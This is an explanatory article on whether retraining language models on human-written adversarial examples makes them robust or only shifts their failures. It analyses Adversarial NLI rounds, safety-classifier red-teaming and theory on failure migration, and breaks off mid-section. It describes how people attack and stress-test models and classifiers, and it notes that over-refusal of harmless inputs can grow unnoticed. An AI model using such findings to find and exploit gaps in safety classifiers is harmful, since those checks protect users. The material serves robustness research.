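# Does training on human-written adversarial data make models robust, or does it move their failures elsewhere?

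## Human-written adversarial data and what counts as robustness

A machine learning model is a program that learns a task from examples. Developers supply thousands of texts, each with the correct answer (the label), and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers mostly match the labels. These models often score very well on new examples of the same kind but fail on simple inputs that are worded differently. One remedy is to ask people to look for such inputs and then retrain the model on what they find. Human-written adversarial data consists of inputs that people wrote while trying to make a particular model fail, together with the correct labels.

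Retraining on human-written adversarial data might make a model more reliable in general. It might instead protect the model only against attacks like those in the data, or leave it just as easy to break in other ways. The published results are mixed, partly because researchers have measured different things.

Companies that run chatbots face the same uncertainty every time they patch one. Users and hired testers report prompts that draw out harmful or wrong replies, and developers train the next version on those prompts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the risks of advanced AI, describes a "cat and mouse" game in which developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, and attackers keep finding others. It mentions one public effort that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. If a patch covers only the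 reported wording, developers will need a report for every wording. If it also disturbs other behavior, they have to test for problems nobody has reported.

### How people collect the data

One example of the procedure comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a passage entails a statement (makes it definitely true), contradicts it, or does neither. For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave each paid worker a passage and a target label. One passage explained that people use melee weapons in hand-to-hand combat, whereas ranged weapons act at a distance. The target label was contradiction, so the worker had to write a statement that the passage makes false, and wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model labeled the statement as entailment, so the attack succeeded.

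Most attempts fail to fool the model. After each one, the worker sees the probability the model assigned to every label, which shows how close the attempt came. The worker then rewrites the statement and tries again, up to five times per passage in the first round of the study and ten times in later rounds. When the model's answer differs from the worker's label, two verifiers check the example, because the worker may be the one who is wrong. A third verifier breaks any tie. The melee statement needed a third verifier, and the final vote was two for "contradiction" and one for "neither".

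At the end of the round, the researchers set some examples aside for testing, add the rest to the training data, train a new model and send the workers back to attack it. This cycle is called an adversarial round, and the model under attack is the target model, or model in the loop. Nie and colleagues also trained on attempts that failed to fool the model, so "adversarial" describes what the writers were trying to do, whether or not they succeeded.

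Collection is dynamic if researchers retrain the target model after each round, and static if they keep the same model throughout. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) used both methods and had a third group of writers work without seeing a model. Data written this way, for the same task and by similar people but with no model to fool, is called standard data. It is an important control because most models improve with more examples, whatever their source. An equal-size comparison removes this effect by training models on the same number of examples and varying only how people wrote them.

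### The other tasks, and how researchers score them

Much of the remaining evidence comes from question answering in which the model must select a span, or run of consecutive words, from a passage. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) is a dataset of more than 100,000 such questions. One is "What causes precipitation to fall?", and the answer in the passage is "gravity". In *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020), people write questions for this task with a model answering them as they write. The writer asks a question and highlights the right answer, a program compares that answer with the model's, and the writer keeps trying until the two answers differ enough. The validation and test sets include only questions for which at least one of three other people could find the writer's answer.

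Other studies use classifiers that detect offensive or injurious text. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) asked workers for messages that the classifier marked as safe but that people would find out of place in a friendly chat with a new online acquaintance. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used a program that continues short stories and a classifier meant to block any continuation in which a character gets hurt. Attackers in both studies looked for harmful text that the classifier would pass as safe. They were not asked to find harmless text that it would block, so over-refusal, the flagging of harmless inputs that resemble harmful ones, could grow without any attacker reporting it.

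Six scores recur in these studies:

- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct.
- Exact match is the share of selected spans that are identical to a correct answer, ignoring punctuation and articles.
- Precision is the share of the items a classifier flags that deserve the flag.
- Recall is the share of the items deserving a flag that the classifier catches.
- The false negative rate is the share it misses, or one minus recall.
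- F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it stays close to the worse of the two when they are far apart.

Accuracy is misleading when one class is rare. Google's teaching material on machine learning explains that if a class makes up 1% of the data, a model that always answers "no" is 99% accurate and useless. In the test sets of Dinan and colleagues, safe messages outnumber offensive ones nine to one, so a classifier that passed everything would be 90% accurate but have zero recall on offensive messages. Dinan and colleagues therefore prefer F1 on the offensive class. Ziegler and colleagues report false negative rates because they treat every missed injury as a catastrophic failure.

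For question answering, F1 measures the overlap in words between two spans. Suppose the writer highlights "New York" and the model selects "New York City". Two of the model's three words are right (precision 2/3) and its answer includes both of the writer's words (recall 1), which gives an F1 of 80%. Exact match would count the same answer as an error. Bartolo and colleagues count an attack as successful only when F1 is no higher than 40%, so the writer's attack would fail.

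### Four measures of a retrained model

The easiest measure is the score on a held-out adversarial test set, whose examples were not used in training. It requires no new attackers, but it tests only old attacks. Nie and colleagues' test sets contain only examples that the target model got wrong, so a model that was the only target in its round scores zero on that round by design. Its successor cannot do worse and is almost guaranteed to do better. A model may also gain by picking up the habits of particular writers, so Nie and colleagues reserved some writers for the test set alone to check for this.

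An out-of-domain test set comes from a source or a writing procedure that the training data did not use. Some of these test sets differ more from the training data than others. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested their models on 12 existing datasets, including biomedical and textbook questions. Wallace and colleagues used the same ten passages for training and testing, but wrote 1,000 new test statements with the help of five outside researchers and no model in the loop. A good score on these statements shows that a model can cope with a different style of writing about familiar passages, but is weaker evidence that it can cope with unfamiliar ones.

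The fooling rate is the share of human attempts that make the target model fail, and researchers call it "verified" when other people have confirmed the labels. Attackers can change tactics, which a stored test set doesn't allow. However, the rate depends on who the attackers are and what they have to work with. Nie and colleagues note that it tracks the model's quality only if the annotators and the difficulty of the passages stay constant. In *Dynabench*, which describes a web platform for collecting this kind of data, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) caution against comparing rates across tasks because the interfaces and target models differ. The limit on tries can also matter. A writer allowed ten tries instead of five will spend more of them on passages where the model is hard to fool, which can lower the rate even if the model hasn't changed.

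Time per successful attack is how long people need to find one confirmed failure. Each working day, Ziegler and colleagues randomly assigned each contractor to one of several classifiers without revealing which, so that neither skill nor expectation would favor one classifier. This time still depends on the attackers' tools, and the same study timed people with and without software that suggested word substitutions. It measures search effort, and a model that takes a long time to attack may still have many failures if they are hard to spot.

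The four measures can disagree because they use different inputs. Last month's attacks may stop working while new kinds of attack succeed as often as before. Attacks may take longer to find because the easiest failures are gone, while ordinary users still meet errors at the old rate. Ziegler and colleagues found that attacks took longer but results on ordinary text did not change. A model can also do better on questions from a dozen sources and still fail within minutes when someone searches for its weaknesses.

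### Three possible outcomes

Go back to the melee weapons, and suppose that researchers retrain the model on that statement and a few thousand others.

If training on human-written adversarial data makes a model generally robust, the model gets better at telling what a passage rules out, whatever the subject or phrasing. Kaushik and colleagues say the hope is that harder examples will make a model rely less on superficial patterns, such as treating the word "not" as a sign of contradiction.

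Under local repair, the model learns to handle statements that join a true claim to a false one with "and", and little else changes.

Failure migration, often called "whack-a-mole", happens when a model's discovered failures move to other kinds of input. Attackers might switch from "and" to dates and arithmetic and succeed as often as before. Or the model might begin to reject true statements that contain "and", which would affect ordinary users even without an attacker. Kiela and colleagues also worry about cyclical "progress", in which annotators focus so heavily on one weakness that the improved model loses what it learned in earlier rounds. They advise testing on data from every round so far, along with any good fixed test sets.

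| Measure | General robustness | Local repair | Failure migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out adversarial score, similar attacks | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Held-out adversarial score, different attacks | Rises | Little change | Little change or a fall |
| Out-of-domain score | Rises | Little change | Little change or a fall |
| Fooling rate | Falls | Falls until attackers change approach | Much as before |
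| Time per successful attack | Rises | Rises until attackers change approach | Much as before |

All three outcomes would improve the score on attacks similar to those in the training data, so a study that reports only that score can't show which one occurred. Local repair and failure migration are also harder to tell apart than the columns suggest. If a model has many other weaknesses, a narrow repair will look like migration once attackers move on to them, even though the retraining created no new ones.

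### Exposed and induced failures

A failure found after retraining may be either exposed or induced. An exposed failure is one the model already had but people found only after easier ones were repaired. An induced failure is one the retraining caused. Exposed failures are a reason to continue, since each round uncovers more existing problems. If the failures are induced, another round of the same kind could make matters worse.

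Researchers can begin to tell exposed failures from induced ones by running the same input through the old model and the new one. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a study of image classifiers, sorts the results into four cases: both models are right, both are wrong, only the new one is right (a positive flip), or only the old one is right (a negative flip). Induced failures are negative flips, and exposed failures are among the inputs that both models get wrong.

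A model's average score can improve even when the new version gets some inputs wrong that the old one got right, which are called negative flips. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied ordinary updates to openly available language models, not adversarial retraining, and give an example from the Qwen family. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, the older version answered "blue whale", which the test counts as correct, and the newer one answered "howler monkey". Negative flip rates from different papers may not be comparable, because *Positive-Congruent Training* divides by all test inputs, whereas Sheng and Lu divide only by those the old model got right. If the old model got 800 of 1,000 inputs right and the new one gets 40 of those 800 wrong, the rate is 4% by the first definition and 5% by the second.

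A negative flip alone is not enough to show that the adversarial data did harm. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) reports that such flips are common in language tasks even after the slightest changes to the training process, so some would appear whatever data the researchers had added. The choice of test inputs can also mislead. Attackers keep the inputs that the new model gets wrong, and the old model will get some of those right even if the two models are equally good overall. A fair comparison therefore needs test inputs that were not chosen to fool either model, and a second model retrained on the same amount of standard data. Only flips beyond the number that the second model produces are evidence against the adversarial examples.

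## Why retraining on found errors could help, do little or do harm

Retraining adjusts a model to lower its average loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are, over all the training examples. Adding human-written adversarial data changes what goes into that average. The training distribution becomes a mixture:

T = (1 − w) × S + w × A(f)

S is the standard data, which we assume for now represents the inputs the model receives in normal use. A(f) is the distribution of inputs that people write when they attack model f, so it changes whenever the model does. w is the share of training examples that come from attacks.

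To keep the arithmetic simple, we can treat loss as the error rate. The average that retraining lowers is then (1 − w) times the error on standard data plus w times the error on the attacks. If the error on the attacks drops by d points, this average still falls as long as the error on standard data rises by less than w/(1 − w) × d points. For example, if a fifth of the examples are attacks (w = 0.2) and retraining cuts the error on them by 40 points, the average falls as long as the error on standard data rises by less than 10 points.

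A very low average error limits the error on each part of the data. If the average is 4% and a fifth of the examples are attacks, the error on standard data can't exceed 5%. But the average doesn't include errors on the new attacks that people will write against the retrained model.

Developers can choose w, but no single value suits every case. In *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, Ben-David and colleagues (2010) derive the best weighting of two data sources from how much they differ, how many examples each has and how complex the model is.

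### A worked example

Suppose a language inference model is used on four kinds of statement, with invented numbers for each. Ordinary statements make up 90% of the inputs, and the model gets 5% of them wrong. Negated statements make up 6%, and it gets half of them wrong. Figurative statements make up 3% and have an error rate of 60%, while statements that depend on context make up 1% and have an error rate of 80%. Attackers find the weakness on negation, and retraining on their examples cuts the error rate there to 10%. The table shows the number of errors per 1,000 inputs.

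| Kind of input | Inputs | Errors at the start | Errors if only negation changes | Errors if ordinary inputs also get worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 45 | 45 | 72 |
| Negated | 60 | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| Figurative | 30 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Context-dependent | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 101 | 77 | 104 |

If nothing else changes, the total error falls from 10.1% to 7.7%, which is 24 fewer errors per 1,000 inputs. A rise of 2.7 percentage points in the error on ordinary inputs would cancel that gain. If retraining raises that error from 5% to 8%, the total becomes 10.4%, which is worse than at the start.

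The developers could easily miss this harm. When a fifth of the training examples come from attacks on negation, the average error on the mixture falls from 18.1% to 10.3% even in the harmful case. The fooling rate wouldn't reveal it either, because attackers who move to figurative language succeed 60% of the time, more often than they originally did with negation, whether or not the model got worse on ordinary inputs.

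### How correct examples can do harm

Training on correctly labeled examples can make a model worse at some things, as research on machine-made attacks shows. In that work, an algorithm makes tiny changes to an image until a classifier mislabels it, and the developers train on the altered images. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports that on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, training of this kind raised accuracy on altered images from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered it on unaltered ones from 95.2% to 87.3%.

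Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, explain how this can happen even when some model would do well on both kinds of input. Their simplest case is a model that multiplies three features by three weights and adds the results. The true weights are 10, 0 and 4. The only standard training example contains just one unit of the third feature, so its correct answer is 4. Many sets of weights fit that example, and the training procedure picks the smallest, which is 0, 0 and 4. The second weight is right by luck, and the first is off by 10.

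Now we add a correct example with one unit each of the first and second features and an answer of 10. The smallest weights that fit both examples are 5, 5 and 4, because the data don't separate the effects of the first two features. This improves the first weight but worsens the second, so the model's average squared error goes up if the second feature has more than three times the variance of the first in normal use.

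One more example containing only the second feature would fix the problem. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the harm disappears once the standard and extra examples together determine every weight. They also found that the loss of ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew. This suggests that this kind of harm comes from too few examples, and that developers can reduce it by collecting more. But a language model is far more complicated than a model with three weights, so the example shows only that the harm is possible.

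Adding more hard training examples can also raise accuracy on unaltered hard inputs while lowering it on the same inputs after an attack. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) shows this in a mathematical model of training against machine-made changes.

### Why a repair may not carry over

The worked example assumed that learning about negation doesn't help a model with figurative language. A real model might improve on both, depending on how the new inputs relate to the old ones. Researchers usually start by assuming covariate shift, which means that the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to any given input stays the same. For example, the statement about melee weapons contradicts its passage whether an attacker or an ordinary user wrote it.

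Kaushik and colleagues note that most language research relies on this assumption without saying so, and that it often fails. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American English speakers would say no, but some pedants and regulators have argued that it does. If the attackers would say yes and the users would say no, the right answer changes along with the inputs.

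Even when covariate shift holds, it guarantees very little. Kaushik and colleagues cite *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010), which proves that, without further assumptions, no method can learn a classifier that is robust to changes in the distribution of inputs. One of its examples uses the numbers 0 to 11, with every odd number labelled 0 and every even number labelled 1. A learner is trained on the odd numbers and tested on the even ones. Covariate shift holds because each number has one fixed label, and the two sets lie close together on the number line. But the learner has seen only the label 0, so it predicts 0 for nearly everything and fails the test.

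The general argument uses two hypothetical worlds with identical training data and opposite labels on the test inputs. Because the training data is identical, the learner gives the same answers in both worlds, and every answer that is right in one is wrong in the other. Its error rates in the two worlds therefore add up to 100%, so it gets at least half of the test wrong in at least one of them.

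Learning does carry over if two other conditions both hold. First, the training and test inputs must be similar, meaning that any two candidate models disagree about equally often on each. Second, at least one candidate must do well on both. The number example fails the second condition because its candidates are cutoffs, which assign 1 to every number below some point and 0 to every number above it, and no cutoff can separate odd numbers from even ones.

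This result concerns learners with no labeled examples of the new inputs, so it applies to the next kind of attack rather than to attacks that people have already written and labeled. It is also a worst case, and Ben-David, Luu and colleagues acknowledge that learning often carries over in practice. Fixing a model's errors on negation might well help with figurative language if both depend on the same skill, but covariate shift alone is no reason to expect it.

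### The argument from coverage

If fixing one kind of error doesn't fix others, developers could still try to collect examples of every kind. Optimists expect repeated attacks to achieve this eventually. Nie and colleagues call their method a "moving target" and say it could continue indefinitely. Once a model handles negation, for example, writers who want to fool it have to try something else. Wallace and colleagues argue that, if continued indefinitely, this process would cover most of the phenomena that matter for a task.

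In the worked example, three rounds of retraining might fix errors on negation, figurative language and context in turn. If the error rate for each ended at 10% and the rate for ordinary inputs stayed at 5%, the total error rate would fall from 10.1% to 5.5%. Attackers would succeed at most 10% of the time, whichever kind of input they chose.

Standard data may never achieve this, because its writers tend to repeat themselves. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier findings that crowdsourced sentences cover a narrow range of words, sentence structures and kinds of reasoning. Collecting more of these sentences therefore adds little. When people can see a model's mistakes as they write, they also find what Kiela and colleagues call "unknown unknowns", failures that nobody would have thought to look for.

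The argument holds only if the number of phenomena is manageable, writers move on when a trick stops working, and repairs survive later rounds. A few rounds can't properly test whether repairs survive, which is one reason Wallace and colleagues ran twenty.

### The objection that the data become too narrow

Bowman and Dahl doubt that collecting examples a model gets wrong produces a broad test set. Such a set can omit skills that the task requires, because the model used to build it already has them. They call this "mode-seeking (as opposed to mass covering)", meaning that the examples cluster around a few weaknesses instead of covering the whole task. A new model can then top the leaderboard by making different errors, because the test lacks the inputs that would reveal them. Wallace and colleagues raise the same worry about training data.

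Some evidence suggests that writers do narrow their efforts. In a randomized study, Kaushik and colleagues compared sets of 1,130 questions written with and without BERT, a Google language model, as the target. The standard set had 148 questions beginning with "when", compared with 103 in a random selection of the adversarial attempts and 50 in the set of attempts that fooled BERT. The fall from 148 to 103 suggests that writers asked fewer questions about dates, perhaps because they saw BERT answer them correctly. The further fall to 50 comes from keeping only the questions that fooled BERT. Questions that required numerical reasoning rose from 7 in a sample of 100 standard questions to 18 in a sample of 100 adversarial attempts.

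This narrowing is a serious flaw in a test set, but in training data developers can counter it by keeping the standard data in the mixture. How well this works depends on the proportions. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, analyze a mixture in which the original data and the attacks from each round get equal weight. The original data then make up a quarter of the mixture after three rounds and less than 5% after twenty. By that point, a model with an average error of 2% on the mixture could be getting as much as 42% of the original data wrong. Developers don't have to use equal weights, but if they keep adding attacks and no standard data, the share of standard data will still shrink.

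### Data chosen for one model may not suit another

Attacks are expensive to collect, so developers will want to reuse them on later models, but research on active learning gives a reason for caution. In active learning, a model selects the unlabeled examples it is least certain about and people label them, in the hope that these will improve the model more than a random selection would. Burr Settles warned in a 2009 survey, quoted in *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023), that the resulting training set is "inherently tied to the model that was used to generate it". It might be less useful for a different type of model.

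In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) had three types of model each choose training data from four text classification datasets. They then trained all three models on each chosen set and compared them with models trained on random samples of the same size. Models trained on data they had chosen themselves did better than those trained on random samples in 60.9% of comparisons, while models trained on data chosen by a different model did better in 37.5%.

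The differences were often small. On the task of telling objective sentences from subjective ones, one type of neural network scored 87.6% when trained on data selected using that same network, 86.7% with random data and 85.8% with data selected using another network. The results also depended on the task. For finding the names of people, places and organizations in text, actively selected data generally beat random data even when it was used to train a different model.

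Active learning is only loosely comparable to collecting human-written attacks. An active learner selects existing texts, whereas an attacker writes new ones, and a person's idea of a tricky sentence may be less specific to one model than a model's own uncertainty. But in both methods, one model's weaknesses influence which examples end up in the data. An attack set collected against last year's model could therefore help this year's model less than the same number of standard examples would. Developers can find out only by training on each set and comparing the results.

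### Whether the failures run out

The argument from coverage is much stronger if the supply of failures is limited, and Shirali and colleagues prove that it is, under ideal conditions. Suppose that every input has a correct label, attackers find all of each model's errors, and every new model fits its training data perfectly. Then no model repeats an earlier model's error, so fewer than 20 models can each get more than 5% of all inputs wrong.

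If imperfect training leaves each model wrong on up to a small share ε of its training mixture, a majority vote among the models from three rounds can reduce the error to roughly ε², provided that the original data resemble the inputs that matter. With ε at 5%, this is about 0.25%. But Shirali and colleagues construct cases in which further rounds never bring the error below ε²/8, because later models lose what earlier ones had learned. A more complex scheme, which combines models from nine rounds, reduces the error to roughly ε³ but also has a lower limit.

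These are worst cases, so the researchers also ran simulations that gave extra weight to misclassified examples instead of having people write new ones. They did 100 runs on CIFAR-10 and 50 on a language inference dataset. The error leveled off above zero on both, even though they had chosen examples that a single model could all classify correctly.

With ε at 5%, the floor of ε²/8 is about one input in 3,200. Most users would never notice a rate that low, but an attacker needs only one such input.

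Wrong or disputed labels make matters worse. No model can learn to predict random labels, so examples with them keep turning up as failures and going back into the training data. Shirali and colleagues prove that if the share of random labels is larger than ε, such examples can come to make up a substantial part of the mixture. Genuine disagreement about labels could have a similar effect, and it is common in this field. Bowman and Dahl cite a finding that about 20% of examples across several language inference datasets are significantly ambiguous, which makes the verifiers' work more important.

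More recent work gives reason for pessimism about the supply of errors, but it concerns machine-made changes to images. In a March 2026 preprint, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli studied all the images that a network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat". A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. The researchers estimate that real photographs of one class vary in only about 10 to 20 independent ways, while the images that an ordinary network confidently classifies as cats vary in about 3,060. These images fill so much of the space of possible images that almost any picture is a small change away from one of them. Their number grows exponentially with the number of ways they can vary, which is why the researchers call the mismatch with human perception "exponential misalignment".

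Across 18 networks, those more resistant to attack had fewer dimensions of this kind, but even the most robust had about 250, compared with 10 for real photographs by the same measure. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks will remain vulnerable until this gap closes, which suggests that fixing one failure at a time would not be enough.

They expect something similar in language, where very many strings of gibberish might lead a model to the same next word, but they did not test this conjecture. People who attack a model by hand mostly write sentences that make sense, and other people have to agree on the right answer, which rules out nearly all the gibberish. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how many failures remain among sentences a person would write.

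## Three adversarial rounds in language inference

If the coverage argument is right, a model should have fewer and fewer failures as it is repeatedly attacked and repaired. Nie and colleagues tried this for three rounds and collected 162,865 training examples. The share of attacks that succeeded fell by more than half, but the adversarial data were only one of several things that changed between rounds. The study's most useful evidence comes from a model that the writers had stopped attacking.

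### The targets and the checks

The first target was a BERT model that Nie and colleagues had trained on SNLI and MNLI, which together hold about 943,000 ordinary inference examples. Paid workers on Mechanical Turk tried to fool it using short passages from Wikipedia.

For round 2 the researchers switched to RoBERTa, a stronger model with the same basic design. They trained it on SNLI, MNLI, the round 1 data and FEVER, a dataset that pairs factual claims with evidence. They trained several copies from different random starting points and picked one at random for each attempt, so that writers couldn't exploit one copy's quirks. Round 3 used a similar group of models, also trained on the round 2 data. Its passages came from news, fiction, court and debate transcripts and how-to articles as well as Wikipedia.

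| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | BERT | RoBERTa group | RoBERTa group | RoBERTa group |
| Tries allowed per passage | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Training examples collected | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 | 19,920 |
| Verified fooling rate | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| Average tries | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| Median seconds per verified success | 125 | 189 | 157 | 190 |

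Verifiers did not confirm many of the apparent successes. In round 1, BERT disagreed with the writer on 29.7% of attempts, but verifiers confirmed the writer's label on only 18.3% of attempts. In rounds 2 and 3, they confirmed about half of the apparent successes. The confirmed labels seem to be as reliable as those in ordinary datasets. Individual verifiers chose the writer's label 84% to 86% of the time, about as often as for SNLI and MNLI. Nobody checked the labels of the failed attacks in the training data.

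### Why the fooling rate fell

The big drop, from 18.3% to 8.1%, came when the researchers replaced BERT with RoBERTa and doubled the number of tries. They also raised the pay as the task got harder, which may have led the writers to put in more effort and made the drop smaller.

Switching from BERT to RoBERTa accounts for much of the improvement on the round 1 test set. A RoBERTa model trained without adversarial data got 54.0% of those examples right, all of which had fooled BERT. Adding the round 1 data to its training set raised its score to 68.7%.

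Rounds 2 and 3 used the same type of model and the same limit on tries, but round 3 added new genres, so the cleaner comparison uses only Wikipedia passages. On these, the verified fooling rate fell by about a seventh, from 8.1% to 6.9%, after the model trained on 45,000 more adversarial examples. Writers needed more tries, but the median time per success hardly changed, at about three minutes. Across all passages the rate rose slightly, to 8.6%, probably because the model had seen less text like that in the new genres.

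### Why each target fails its own test

Each round's test set contains only examples that fooled that round's target model, so a retrained model can look better on it even if it has learned nothing.

Suppose writers make 1,000 attempts to fool a model. Two equally good models would each get 100 of them wrong, with 50 errors in common. If the writers attack the first model, the test set consists of its 100 errors, so the first model scores 0% and the second scores 50%. Retraining the first model on its old data from a new random starting point could produce a similar jump.

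Using a group of models reduced this effect but didn't remove it. A test example had to fool only the copy that was active, so other copies could still get it right. But the targets in rounds 2 and 3 scored 19.3% and 20.4% on their own test sets, below the 33% expected from random guessing, so the copies evidently shared many weaknesses. A RoBERTa model trained only on SNLI and MNLI evidently shared them too, since it scored 25.4% and 22.1% on the same sets although nobody had attacked it.

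One explanation is that these examples are hard for every model. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* by training a range of models on SNLI and MNLI and evaluating them on the adversarial examples. On rounds 2 and 3, most models scored at chance, and only the largest versions of DeBERTa, a newer model, did better. RoBERTa, the model these rounds targeted, scored markedly below chance.

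Phang and colleagues tested only two models that people had written attacks against, so they draw no firm conclusion about human-written attacks. They had more evidence on automatic filtering, in which a program removes the examples that are easy for a chosen model. They filtered four ordinary datasets with each of 18 models. On the filtered data, a separately trained version of the model used for filtering usually fell several places in the ranking. Filtering with stronger models also left more examples whose labels people had disagreed about. Phang and colleagues recommend against judging the difficulty of an adversarial test set by the score of the model it was built to target.

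In Adversarial NLI, adding the round 2 data to training raised RoBERTa's score on the round 2 test by 25 points, from 19.3% to 44.3%. BERT, which was not the target in that round, gained 12.6 points. In round 3, RoBERTa gained 24 points and BERT gained 12.7. The comparison is rough because the models differ in other ways, but about half of RoBERTa's apparent progress may come from its artificially low starting point.

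### How much carried over to the next round

BERT was the target only in round 1, so its scores on rounds 2 and 3 are a better measure of what it learned from the data.

| Training data for BERT | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MNLI | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 91.3% |
| Plus round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% | 91.3% |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% | 90.9% |
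| Plus rounds 1, 2 and 3 | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% | 90.9% |

After training on round 1 data, BERT scored 32.6% on round 2 and 29.3% on round 3, no better than guessing. Adding round 2 data brought its round 3 score to 33.4%, still at chance. That score rose to 46.1% only when round 3 data was added. On both rounds 2 and 3, adding data from the same round raised the score by nearly 13 points, while adding data from an earlier round raised it by about four at most. The test sets have 1,000 to 1,200 examples, so a score near 33% is uncertain by almost three points either way, and the small gains from earlier rounds are doubtful.

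The test sets are biased towards making this look like local repair. The writers in round 2 were attacking a RoBERTa model that had already trained on the round 1 data. If those data had taught it to handle some trick, attacks using that trick failed and were left out of the test set. BERT's scores therefore show that the first repair left many failures, but they can't show how many it removed. The later twenty-round experiment avoided this problem by using statements that people wrote without trying to fool a model.

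The results in the table are more encouraging about whether repairs last. BERT's score on round 1 rose from 44.2% to 57.3% when the round 2 data was added to its training, and stayed there after round 3. The round 3 data also improved its score on round 2. Scores on old attacks would have fallen if each new round of training had undone the earlier repairs. BERT also lost little accuracy on ordinary test sets, dropping 0.4 points on SNLI and about one point on MNLI.

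### Clues in the wording

A model may improve on these tests without getting better at comparing a statement with a passage. To check for this, Nie and colleagues trained a version of RoBERTa with only the statements as input. The task requires the passage, so any score above chance must come from how people word true, false and undecided statements.

This version scored 29% to 33% on the three adversarial rounds when trained on SNLI and MNLI, and 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% when the researchers added the adversarial data and FEVER. The normal model, which sees the passages, scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4%. Seeing the passages added less than three points in rounds 2 and 3.

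Nie and colleagues take this as a sign of how difficult the tests are, but it also means that the attackers' wording gives away some of the labels. A model could make most of its gain on rounds 2 and 3 by learning those clues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, also found such clues. Their simple classifier used only the words and word pairs in the statement, and it scored 42% to 43% on all three rounds. They also removed every noun from the passages and statements, and the RoBERTa model of Nie and colleagues then scored only about 34% on rounds 2 and 3. Words such as "not" therefore can't fully explain its original score, although nouns in the statements could also be clues.

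The model may have learned the habits of particular writers as well. Before any adversarial training, RoBERTa scored almost the same on the combined test set (31.1%) as on examples by writers absent from the training data (31.4%). After training on all the data, it scored 53.7% on the combined set and 49.7% on the unfamiliar writers' examples. A few points of the improvement therefore seem to depend on familiar writers, although Nie and colleagues call such differences negligible.

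### Comparisons with ordinary data

To compare training sets of equal size, the researchers started with a reduced set of SNLI and MNLI data, then added either more of the same data or an equal number of adversarial examples. The figures below are RoBERTa's accuracy. The MNLI row uses test passages from the same genres as MNLI's training data.

| Test | More ordinary data | Adversarial data instead |
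|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 45.1% | 72.6% |
| Round 2 | 26.1% | 42.9% |
| Round 3 | 27.1% | 42.0% |
| SNLI | 92.5% | 92.3% |
| MNLI | 89.8% | 90.3% |

The extra accuracy on attacks did not come from a larger training set, and accuracy on ordinary inputs barely changed.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of writing to fool a model from the effect of training on longer passages. SNLI's passages are short image captions, whereas the adversarial passages run to several sentences. A model trained on the longer passages might do better on them even if the writers hadn't tried to fool a model. Nie and colleagues had no group write about the same passages without a model to fool, for comparison.

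Training on successful attacks was much more useful than training on an equal number of unsuccessful ones, especially in later rounds. But only the successful attacks had verified labels, and the test sets consist entirely of successful attacks, so the comparison favors them. Later work on question answering reached a different conclusion.

When RoBERTa trained only on adversarial examples instead of on all the data, its accuracy fell from 92.6% to 83.5% on SNLI and from 91.0% to 86.3% on MNLI. Some of this loss must come from having far less data, since the adversarial set is about a sixth of the size of SNLI and MNLI combined. Even so, RoBERTa reached the same level on MNLI as BERT, a weaker model, did with all 943,000 ordinary examples. Models can clearly learn much of the general task from adversarial data, but they do better when it is added to ordinary data than when it replaces it.

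The researchers also used "stress tests", which other teams had built using rules to test one skill at a time. These come closer to testing general robustness because no attacker wrote them. Before each test, the researchers tuned their models on separate examples of the same kind. Adding the adversarial data raised RoBERTa's accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, and on one of two antonym sets from 81.6% to 85.9%. Its scores for negation, spelling errors and misleading word overlap changed by less than a point.

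Nie and colleagues list negation and word overlap among the tests that benefit most, but their figures for RoBERTa do not support this. The figures do show a real improvement in a skill that the attackers had targeted heavily, and this improvement carried over to examples written in a completely different way.

### How the successful attacks changed

If attackers move on when a trick stops working, the kinds of inference in successful attacks should change from round to round. An expert labeled 500 successful attacks from each round, and numerical reasoning became rarer, falling from 38% of examples in round 1 to 32% in round 2. For round 3, the paper reports 10% in its table and 17% in its text. The table's three-round average of 27% is consistent with the lower figure.

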